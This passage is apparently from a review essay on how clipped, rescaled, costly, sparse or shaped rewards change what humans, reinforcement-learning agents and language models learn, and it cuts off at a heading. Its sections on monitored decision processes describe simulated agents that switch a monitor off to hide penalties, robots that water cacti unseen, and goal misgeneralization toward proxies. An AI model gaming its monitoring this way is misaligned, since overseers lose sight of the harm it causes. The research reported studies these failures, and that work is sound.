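People can also change how they learn when they have a reason to. Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, tested whether people store absolute values when they expect to compare options across contexts. According to Molinaro and Collins, participants who had faced choices that mixed options from different contexts were less biased by context afterwards. They also describe an experiment in which Hayes and Wedell interrupted the learning phase to ask some people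 how they felt about the options and others how much they expected the options to pay. The people asked about expected payoffs were less biased by context in the transfer test.

Neither change gave people a better reward channel, yet they could store more of the real amounts once they had a reason to. This is evidence against a fixed limit that forces them to discard this information. It is consistent with efficient coding, since an efficient learner would store absolute values only when it expected to need them. But according to Bavard and Palminteri, no such manipulation has yet removed the effect of context entirely.

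A more direct test would burden people's memory only while they learn, and then give them a transfer test without the burden. We'd expect more reversals if people rescale rewards to save capacity, and fewer if rescaling itself takes memory. The repetition account also predicts more reversals if people under load fall back on old choices, so the experimenters would have to set how often each participant chooses each option. Otherwise, a stronger habit could be mistaken for a narrower reward channel.

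## Simulated agents: rewards that are clipped, rescaled or costly to observe

Researchers can easily limit a simulated agent's reward signal while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with a person. They can train the same program once on full rewards and once on limited ones, and they know exactly what each outcome was worth. The longest-running comparison of this kind began when DeepMind deliberately limited the rewards of its game-playing agents.

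### One learning rate for every game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. The program, a *deep Q-network* (DQN), estimates the total future reward from each possible action. Its reward is the change in the game's score, but during training the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They tested the trained agents on the real scores. DeepMind's better-known 2015 version also clipped its rewards.

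A signal with three levels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. DeepMind used three levels so that the same training settings would work for every game, not because it was short of bits. Scores differ enormously between games. The highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues calculate that doubling the values a network has to learn quadruples the changes to its lower layers. If rewards are 100 times larger, those changes are 10,000 times larger, so a learning rate that suits one game can wreck the network in another.

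*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an experiment with a small game called Catch. A standard agent scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards. When the researchers multiplied or divided all rewards by 1,000, it scored less than 0.01, about the same as random play. Scaling all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which course of action is best, but it can stop a learner from finding it.

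### Two pellets beat a ghost

Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt their agent, since it could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues report that in Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost, which is only sometimes possible, earns between 100 and 1,600. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1. If the agent has time either to eat two pellets or to catch a 1,600-point ghost, it learns to eat the pellets, because their clipped reward is 2 and the ghost's is 1, even though the pellets earn only 50 points. Its learned values can be perfectly accurate estimates of the clipped rewards and still rank the two options wrongly by game score.

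Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every point is worth 1 or −1. In most other games, a clipped agent learns to score often rather than to earn as many points as possible. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that many Atari games happen to be designed in a way that rewards scoring often, so clipped agents usually do well. Their success therefore depends on luck, or at least on knowledge about Atari games that the designers built into the reward.

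### Rescaling without losing the scale

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". A target is what the network should have predicted, namely the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate of the rewards to come. The network's estimate for a given screen is

σ(w·h + b) + μ

Here h is what the lower layers compute from the screen, w and b are the weights of the last layer, and μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of recent targets. The bracketed part is the estimate on a normalized scale. When a new target Y arrives, Pop-Art takes three steps.

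1. It updates the scale. The new mean is (1 − β)μ + βY, where β sets how quickly the scale adapts, and a similar rule for the average of Y² gives the new standard deviation.
2. It adjusts the last layer to compensate. The weights w become (σ/σ_new)w, and b becomes (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new. The network's estimate for every screen is then exactly what it was before the scale changed.
3. It trains the network on the difference between the normalized estimate and the normalized target, (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

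The normalized target always stays within √((1 − β)/β) of zero, which is about 100 if β is 0.0001. So the signal that trains the network has a limited range, as in the economists' models, but the estimates can grow as large as the game requires.

The second step prevents the mistake that the diner made with range adaptation. Near the station, the canteens are worth 20 and 40, so μ is 30 and σ is 10, and she stores the better canteen as +1. By the harbour, the restaurants are worth 60 and 90, so μ is 75 and σ is 15, and she stores the worse restaurant as −1. If she reads the canteen's +1 on the new scale, the canteen seems to be worth 75 + 15 = 90, which is more than the restaurant's 60. Pop-Art would have changed the stored +1 to (40 − 75)/15, or about −2.3, when the scale changed. This still stands for 40, so the restaurant worth 60 ranks higher.

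Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how much the second step matters by training small networks to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Most of the numbers were below 1,024, but every thousandth was 65,535. A network with no rescaling learned slowly because the large number forced it to use a low learning rate. A network that rescaled without compensating learned faster, but after each large number its answers for all the small ones were wrong. Pop-Art did much better than either. It could also adapt its scale thousands of times faster than the network without compensation, with a best β of about 0.3 rather than 0.0001, because adapting didn't disturb what it had already learned.

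This resembles the correction that Rustichini and colleagues proposed for monkeys, in which connections get stronger when the neurons that feed them become less sensitive. The simulation shows that such a correction can work for a whole network at once with very little extra memory, but it can't show that brains make it. People's mistakes in transfer tests suggest that their learned values don't get a full correction of this kind, although a habit of repeating choices could also explain many of those mistakes.

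Pop-Art needs the unclipped reward as input, because clipping removes differences in size that no later step can recover. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a clipped reward of 1 could have come from eating a pellet or a ghost.

### What happened without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues then trained an improved version of DQN on 57 Atari games with full rewards and Pop-Art, and compared it with the clipped version. The table gives average scores for some of the games where scores changed most.

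| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Full rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards pursued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent trained on full rewards hunted ghosts. This is very direct evidence that limiting the reward signal can change what a learner pursues.

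The agent with full rewards did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, its median advantage was only 0.4 percentage points, and its mean advantage was 34 points.

In Time Pilot, a more accurate reward led to a lower score. The agent with full rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which gives a lot of points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the agents' short horizon, since both give almost no weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. Clipping made up for this weakness by accident, as the bonus for exploring made up for the simulated bird's faulty planning.

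The other drops in score are harder to interpret. In Star Gunner, the agent with full rewards did worse than random play, which looks more like a failure to learn than a different set of preferences. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the score alone, so they have to watch the agent play, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot.

Rescaling matters more when one network has to learn many games at once, because games with large rewards can otherwise dominate its training. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With unclipped rewards, Pop-Art raised the agent's median score from close to 0% of the human level to 101%. With clipped rewards, it raised the score from about 60% to about 110%, so even with Pop-Art the agent did slightly better on the less accurate signal.

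### Squashing the total

Many later Atari agents compress their values instead. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula, which comes from Pohlen and colleagues. Apart from a small extra term that keeps it easy to invert, a positive value z becomes

h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1

so 8 becomes 2 and 99 becomes 9. The network stores the squashed value of all future rewards together. To update it, the agent undoes the squashing, adds the new reward and squashes the result again.

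Squashing the total avoids one of the errors that come from squashing each reward separately. Suppose an agent can get either eight rewards of 1 or a single reward of 9. If it squashes each reward, the eight small ones add up to 3.3 and the large one becomes 2.2, so the smaller total ranks higher. If it squashes the totals, the eight small rewards come to 2 and the large one to 2.2, so the larger total still ranks higher.

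But when outcomes are random, squashing the total still biases the agent towards sure rewards, as the square-root signal did earlier. The agent would take a sure 3.5 over an even chance of 0 or 8, which averages 4. Pop-Art doesn't have this problem because it only shifts and stretches values.

According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Pohlen and colleagues found that squashing worked significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, and squashing became the usual way to handle full rewards in those games, including in DeepMind's Agent57. Squashing distorts attitudes to risk, but it is presumably more popular because this distortion matters less in these games than stable learning does.

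The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still train on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1, and the paper reports their scores in real points, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that clipping is often acceptable but is not the same as optimizing the game's score. In the Catch experiment, Pop-Art raised the score from near zero to 0.996 when rewards were 1,000 times too large. It made no difference when they were 1,000 times too small, and with ordinary rewards the agent did slightly worse with it than without.

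*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes clipped rewards as partially observable, because the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. In other simulations, the agent must give something up to see the reward at all.

### When looking has a price

Researchers call the setting with a fee for seeing each reward, which Krueger and colleagues study, *active reinforcement learning*. If the fee is c, the agent's loss over n rounds of a repeated choice among a few options is the sum of

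μ* − R + cQ

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, R is the reward the agent got, and Q is 1 if it paid to look and 0 if it didn't. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, point out that when people have to produce the rewards, their labour is a cost of this kind.

Suppose option A gives 1 point 70% of the time and option B gives 1 point 50% of the time. The agent has 1,000 rounds and loses 2 points each time it looks at an option's reward. It plans to look at each option the same number of times, then commit to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie.

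| Looks at each option | Chance of committing to B | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 40% | 84 |
| 5 | 26% | 73 |
| 10 | 18% | 78 |

Looking at each option five times is about the best plan of this type, but it leaves the agent with the worse option about a quarter of the time. For example, if A gives a reward on two of its five looks and B on three, the agent stores 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, stops paying to see rewards, and chooses B for the remaining 990 rounds. Its estimates never change, although the true averages are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. An agent that saw its rewards for free could correct both estimates by trying A now and then, but this one learns nothing from trying A unless it also pays to see the reward.

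Krueger and colleagues explain why a short-sighted agent stops even earlier than it should. In this example, one more success would raise A's average to 0.5, and one more failure would lower B's to 0.5. Neither would change the agent's choice, so a single look seems worthless, although three successes in a row would raise A to 0.625 and change the choice. They propose a rule that estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's mind and compares the total fee for those looks with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule was never quite the best method, but it coped better than the others with both low and high fees.

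An agent can also have good reasons not to learn some values. One test environment is a corridor that splits in two at the end. Since the agent has to walk down the corridor whatever it does, it should observe rewards, and take the penalty for doing so, only at the two ends. Its stored values for the corridor could then be badly wrong without causing a mistake, but they would matter if someone opened a shortcut.

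### How to treat a blank

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) generalized this setting to the kind of monitor described earlier, which passes on a reward or a blank. What the monitor passes on can depend on conditions of its own, such as whether a household robot's owner is at home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

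They give an example with three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives −10 and returning gives +2, while going from B to C gives −1 and returning gives +1. The trip to C is better, with a total of 0 instead of −8. An agent that treats unobserved rewards as zeros will turn the monitor off on the way to A and on for the way back, so the trip seems to be worth +2. If the monitor instead clips rewards to between −1 and 1, both trips seem to be worth 0.

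They also tested five ways of handling missing rewards on a small grid, where reaching a goal gave 1 point, some cells gave −10, and the agent lost 0.2 points each time it saw a reward. The agent that treated missing rewards as zeros walked over the −10 cells with the monitor off. An agent that ignored missing rewards learned only from monitored steps, so it never stopped using the monitor. Two other methods, which stored separate values for the task and for the monitoring, worked only when the agent could switch the monitor on directly. The fifth method always worked. It kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each place, and used the table to fill in missing rewards. Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs.

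Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method finds the best course of action if the agent can keep returning to every situation, can see every reward under some conditions, and is never shown a false one. The proof doesn't cover a monitor that clips rewards, because it shows the agent false values.

Seeing every reward often enough is hard in practice. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi and colleagues compared six ways of exploring. Even a monitor that randomly hid half of the nonzero rewards made optimistic agents settle for a worse course of action. The only method that nearly always succeeded had the agent do whatever it had tried least, regardless of the reward it expected.

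An agent has to assume something about rewards that stay hidden whatever it does. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, once the agent has tried hard enough to see these rewards, it assumes they are as low as possible. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a more valuable treasure, but the agent can never see which. The agent takes the gold and permanently avoids the other path, even if it leads to the treasure.

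### A robot that waters cacti

A table of past rewards doesn't cover situations the agent has never met, so agents in large environments have to generalize. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) simulated a robot that waters plants in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. The robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost points for overwatering or spilling. A neural network learned to predict the rewards, and the robot used these predictions wherever it couldn't see the actual rewards.

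When the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, it still watered plants properly in both halves. The missing rewards did almost no harm, because plants on the right looked like plants on the left.

The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where the robot lost a point for each one it watered but never saw the loss. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The network's average squared error was about two billion times as large for hidden rewards as for visible ones. All the rewards were between −1 and 1, so the ratio is this large mainly because the network predicted the visible rewards almost perfectly. An engineer who checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong.

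In a third room, the robot could see what happened when it watered cacti, but the unmonitored half also contained five new kinds of plant. It watered one of these about four times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for the ordinary plants in the monitored half, although the number varied a lot between runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest this was because of how the robot's input encoded plants. Each kind had a three-digit code, and this one's, 1-0-0, was the exact opposite of the cactus's, 0-1-1. The visible rewards had taught the network to avoid cacti, and it seems to have treated the opposite of a cactus as an especially good plant.

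A more cautious version used 500 networks trained on the same rewards. It repeatedly drew ten of them at random and planned with the one that predicted the least reward. It watered that new plant about a fifth as often as the earlier version did, and ordinary plants slightly more often. This works because the networks make similar predictions about familiar plants and different ones about unfamiliar plants, so it would fail if all 500 made the same wrong prediction.

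A large language model would probably not make this mistake, because it is trained on text about cacti before any reward training begins. Animals have inborn tastes that can fill similar gaps in what rewards teach them. The simulated robots started with neither, so experiments on them can show which values the visible rewards leave undetermined, but not how a learner with prior knowledge would fill them in. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap wrongly, and researchers usually have no list of true rewards to check a language model against, as they do for the grid of plants.

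## Simulated agents and robots: rare rewards against frequent ones

The plant-watering robot earned a point for every dry plant it watered, so it got frequent feedback wherever it could see its rewards. In many other tasks, rewards are sparse. A robot arm that moves at random seldom touches its target, and until it does, it has no evidence that one movement is better than another. Designers therefore often add shaping rewards for progress, but a badly chosen one can change which course of action earns the most reward.

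### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal but did not penalize it for heading away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning rewards on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

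A small example, adapted from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows what went wrong. A circular track has three places, A, B and C, with a turn-off at C that leads to the goal. Each move along the track gives −1 point, and the move from C to the goal gives 100. To encourage the rider, the designer adds 3 points for going from A to B and from B to C. A full lap now earns 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points. The rider can always earn more by doing another lap before turning off, so it never goes to the goal if it values later rewards as much as immediate ones.

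Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step from now compared with a reward now. Suppose γ is 1 and the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6. The rider still gets 3 extra points for each of the first two moves, but it loses 6 when it goes from C back to A. The extra rewards for a lap add up to zero, which leaves only the −3 for the three moves. Potential works like altitude, in that a cyclist who returns to the start has gone down exactly as far as up.

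The same is true with discounting. If γ is 0.9, the three extra rewards are 2.7, 2.4 and −6. Weighted by 1, 0.9 and 0.81, they again add up to zero. Over any n steps, the potential of each situation along the way is added once and subtracted once, so the weighted sum of the extra rewards is

γⁿΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

As n grows, the first term shrinks to zero. The total extra reward is then −Φ(first situation), whatever the agent does. Every course of action gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Klassen points out that near-best behaviour also stays near-best, because a course of action that was 5 points short of the best is still 5 points short.

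When episodes end after a limited time, the potential of the last situation still counts toward the learner's total reward. If a crash at C ended the ride with a potential of 6, the rider would keep those 6 points. Designers can prevent this by giving every ending a potential of zero.

Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about the task to check.

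Potential-based shaping would also have got the fruit picker off the ladder. If each state's potential is its value (0 on the ground, 16.8 on the ladder and 18.9 with the fruit) and γ is 1, the picker gets an extra 16.8 for climbing the ladder, 2.1 for taking the fruit and −18.9 for returning to the ground. Staying on the ladder earns nothing extra, so it still yields −1 per day. A designer can therefore safely reward the picker for improving his prospects, but not for simply having good ones.

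### When the guarantee does not help

The theorem concerns the best course of action, which a learner may never find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, analysed Q-learning, in which the agent stores a value for each action in each situation. He proved that adding a potential-based reward affects the agent's choices in the same way as adding Φ to its initial stored values. The shaping reward therefore acts as a first guess about how good each situation is, and a bad guess can greatly slow learning.

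Suppose an agent in a maze gets −1 per move until it reaches the goal, ten moves away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer sets the potential to 0 at the goal and −50 everywhere else. Each move that doesn't reach the goal then earns an extra 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5 points, for a total of 4. An agent whose stored values all start at 0 might begin by bumping into a wall. Because this earns 4 points, the agent now values it above anything it hasn't tried, and will repeat it forever unless it sometimes acts at random.

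The guarantee still holds in this example. Walking straight to the goal is worth 43.5 points and bumping into the wall forever is worth 40, a difference of 3.5, the same as before shaping. But the agent never learns that the goal is worth more. Without the shaping reward, it would have got −1 for the bump and tried something else. Wiewiora notes that if an agent's initial values are too low, the time it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly.

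### Robot arms that race the clock

An agent can also learn without any reward for progress, as long as it sometimes succeeds by accident. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three rewards for a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its fingertip to a target and keep it there.

| Reward | Points per step | End of the episode |
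|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

The agent receives the same minimum-time reward at every step, so it can learn only from how long each episode lasts. Vasan and colleagues therefore treat this reward as an extreme kind of sparse reward.

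Thirty agents trained with each reward, on an easy version of the task with a large target and a hard version with a small one. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast in the easy version and twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed inside the target longer.

In the hard version, the minimum-time agents earned more guiding reward than the agents trained on it. The guided agents had therefore learned a worse solution even by the measure of their own reward, and had not simply learned a different goal.

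The contact reward is also sparse, at least until the arm finds the target, yet agents trained on it did only slightly better than the guided ones, or about as well. This is surprising because the contact and minimum-time rewards favour almost the same behaviour. An arm that reaches the target after k steps and stays there gets 1,000 − k points from the contact reward and −k from the minimum-time reward. These totals differ only by a constant, so sparsity alone can't explain why the minimum-time agents did best. One possible reason is that they had to stop at the target, which the other agents found difficult. Another is that a reward of −1 makes what the agent has tried look worse than what it hasn't, as in the maze without shaping. Vasan and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

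Learning from the minimum-time reward worked well only if the untrained agent reached the target often enough by chance. As a rule of thumb, Vasan and colleagues looked for at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. The number of hits depends partly on how long the agent may try before the arm moves to a new starting position. A real Franka robot arm hit its target about 13 times in 20,000 steps with a limit of 3 or 6 seconds, but only 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds, probably because it spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions.

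Four real robots, two arms and two small vehicles, learned to reach targets from camera images within a few hours. On the two arms, the minimum-time reward was only slightly better than a guiding reward. The large advantage in simulation may therefore not carry over to real robots, but the experiments show that a sparse reward can be practical for them.

### Learning the road from one reward and the goal from another

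Some tasks, such as driving, are too hard to complete by accident. Designers of self-driving systems therefore usually add many rewards for good driving, but these are easy to get wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them.

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Driving Beyond Privilege*, tried to keep the benefits of frequent rewards without letting them determine what the final driver pursues. They first trained a "teacher" in a driving simulator. In the lane-following task, it got rewards for progress and for driving at about 20 km/h, and penalties for drifting from the centre of the lane, pointing the wrong way, stalling and colliding. The teacher learned a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action, and practised on those predictions.

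They then trained a "student" that earned 1 point for completing the route without a collision and nothing otherwise. During training, the student's world model had to stay close to the teacher's, but the student did not copy the teacher's actions or its estimates of how good situations were.

On lane-following routes that neither had driven before, the student succeeded about 23% more often than the teacher. In a second task, overtaking another car, the student succeeded up to 27 times as often on new routes, so the teacher must have succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts there. The students also did better than agents trained from scratch on the sparse reward, which suggests that the teacher's world model helped.

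This is good evidence that frequent rewards can help an agent learn how the world works even if they are a poor guide to what it should do. But the two weren't completely separated, because the teacher's world model also learned to predict the dense reward and so may represent the details that affected that reward better than others. The new routes were in the same simulated towns as the old ones, and Khanzada and Kwon repeated each experiment only three times.

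### Lasers with no reward for crossing

Reward density is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define it as the share of possible moves that earn a reward. They built a small maze with 101 possible moves, 3 of which led to the exit and earned a reward, for a density of 2.97%. They then blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the density to as much as 3.09%, but an agent that moved at random found the exit less often.

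The example is contrived, since the density hardly changed and the blocked moves were useful. It shows that the measure can be misleading, but not that more frequent rewards generally make tasks harder.

In their main experiments, Molinghen and Lenaerts studied steps that an agent must complete but gets no reward for. Four agents have to cross a grid with coloured laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Each agent earns a point for collecting a gem or reaching the exit, and none for getting past a laser. They tried five learning methods, including two designed to find useful intermediate goals automatically. Those two did no better than a simpler method that was already known to fail. When they removed the unrewarded bottlenecks, agents trained with either of the two methods completed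 the task easily.

On a smaller map with two lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts added a potential-based reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser. The agents learned a good strategy much faster than without it. The researchers then delayed the added reward by one to four steps. The rewards were just as frequent as before, but the longer the delay, the worse the agents did. The placement of rewards can therefore matter more than their number. Placing them well requires knowing which steps are necessary, and designers often lack that knowledge in tasks where progress is hard to judge.

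### The coin, the cheese and the keys

The rewards in these experiments affect how quickly an agent learns and how well it performs, but they don't always determine which goal it learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes *goal misspecification*, in which a developer gives a system a goal that imperfectly represents the intended one, from *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. The circling bicycle is a case of misspecification. The best-known case of misgeneralization is the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

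CoinRun's reward was sparse, but even a potential-based reward for getting closer to the coin would probably not have helped. The coin was next to the end wall in every training level, so an agent heading for the wall would have collected the same extra reward.

More varied training levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, putting the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

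A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

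The agent learned to pursue keys even though it was never rewarded for collecting them, so rewarding only the final result doesn't guarantee that an agent will value only that result. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because keys gave the agent more frequent signs of success than chests did. As in the optimal reward problem, an agent with limited experience may do better by pursuing such a stand-in for the final result.

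Which stand-in for the intended goal an agent learns depends on the agent as well as its training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents mostly generalized by shape instead.

Brown and Young also found that swapping the order of two training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. When they trained an agent on one object and then on another that shared a feature with it, such as its shape, the agent came to value the shared feature more strongly. It valued the second object's new feature much less than it would have otherwise.

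Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule, which helped to inspire Brown and Young's model of their agents, offers a simple explanation. In that rule, the learner predicts a reward by adding up the values of the features it sees, and all of those values change in response to the same prediction error. Suppose a learner has found that crosses earn 1 point, so the value of "cross" is 1. It now gets 1 point for a red cross. It expected that, so the error is zero and the value of "red" stays at 0. If it had started with red crosses and both features were equally noticeable, it would have come to value each at 0.5, even though red crosses earned the same reward.

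### How many unusual levels are enough?

Levels that separate the intended goal from a stand-in, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner, may be rare in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this rarity in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Suppose such levels make up a share α of the training levels, and an agent can earn at most 1 point per level. An agent that always goes to the corner loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 point in each unusual one, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average is within ε of the best possible, the agent can finish with the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε. For example, if one level in a thousand is unusual, ignoring the cheese lowers the agent's average by at most 0.001 points.

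Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training target based on *regret*, the difference between what the agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned. An adversary tries to choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and the reward the agent loses is no longer negligible. They prove that if an agent's regret is at most ε against the best such adversary, its result is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels.

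They tested this in three kinds of maze. With standard training, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless unusual levels made up about 10% of training in two of the mazes and 1% in the third. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1% of levels were unusual, and some worked with fewer. The best method could edit levels to make similar ones, and a separate program gave it the highest possible score for each level. This method worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to one unusual level in 100,000.

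These methods need a source of unusual levels. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into an unusual one, so the adversary could not produce unusual levels if training contained none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create them, the method was able to prevent the problem even then. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels, which designers may not have considered when they wrote it.

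Another approach uses new situations without any rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent called ACE, which trained on levels with the coin at the end and then kept learning, without any information about rewards, in levels with the coin elsewhere. The paper reports that it learned the intended goal. This would be useful where developers can collect new situations more easily than they can score them, but the agent still has to encounter levels where the coin is not at the end.

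### Which mistake is easier to catch?

Designers can often catch a bad shaping reward during training by measuring success separately from reward. The circling bicycle earned plenty of reward but never reached its goal. The CoinRun agent completed its training levels, so counting coins would not have exposed the problem. I therefore expect misgeneralization to go undetected in ordinary testing more often than a bad shaping reward does.

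Neither kind of mistake is always more harmful than the other. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that researchers should compare an agent's results with what would have happened without the agent, as well as with the best possible result. Compared with having no agent, a bicycle that circles an empty field does no harm, and an agent that collects too many keys still does some good because it opens most of the chests. A car that crashes because its designers rewarded speed too much does real damage.

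Rare rewards can also make misgeneralization harder to prevent. To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best score an agent could have earned in each level. Without a program to compute that score, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated it from the highest score their agent had achieved there. In the unusual levels of the keys-and-chests maze, chests were scarce, so the agent seldom earned a high score by chance. The estimates were therefore too low, and the adversary didn't select the levels that would have taught the agent the right goal. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than standard training.

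A potential-based reward for approaching chests might lead the agent to high scores in those levels, and so reveal its regret, without changing which behaviour is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this combination.

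## Language models: training on one number per answer

Language models often learn from rewards as sparse as those in the robot and maze experiments. To train a model on mathematics, developers give it a problem, have it write several complete answers, and run a program that scores each answer 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. This method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, doesn't depend on inattentive human judges. But an answer may contain thousands of words of reasoning, and the program gives one score for all of it.

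### At most one bit per answer

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, count how much these scores can tell the model. If it writes k answers to a problem and each passes with probability p, the scores carry at most k × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the *entropy* of a score, the average information it contains.

| Pass rate | Bits per answer | Bits from eight answers |
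|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Very easy problems are as uninformative as very hard ones, so a pass rate of 99% also gives 0.65 bits. The answers contain far more text than the scores, but the model wrote that text, so without the scores the text gives no information about which answers are right.

Developers can instead use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. A solution contains far more bits than a score, but most of them concern wording and layout, and nothing marks which parts made the solution correct. With scores, features that help an answer pass tend to come with a reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many answers. Morris and colleagues therefore expected that a model could learn from scores while changing very little.

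### Thirteen parameters

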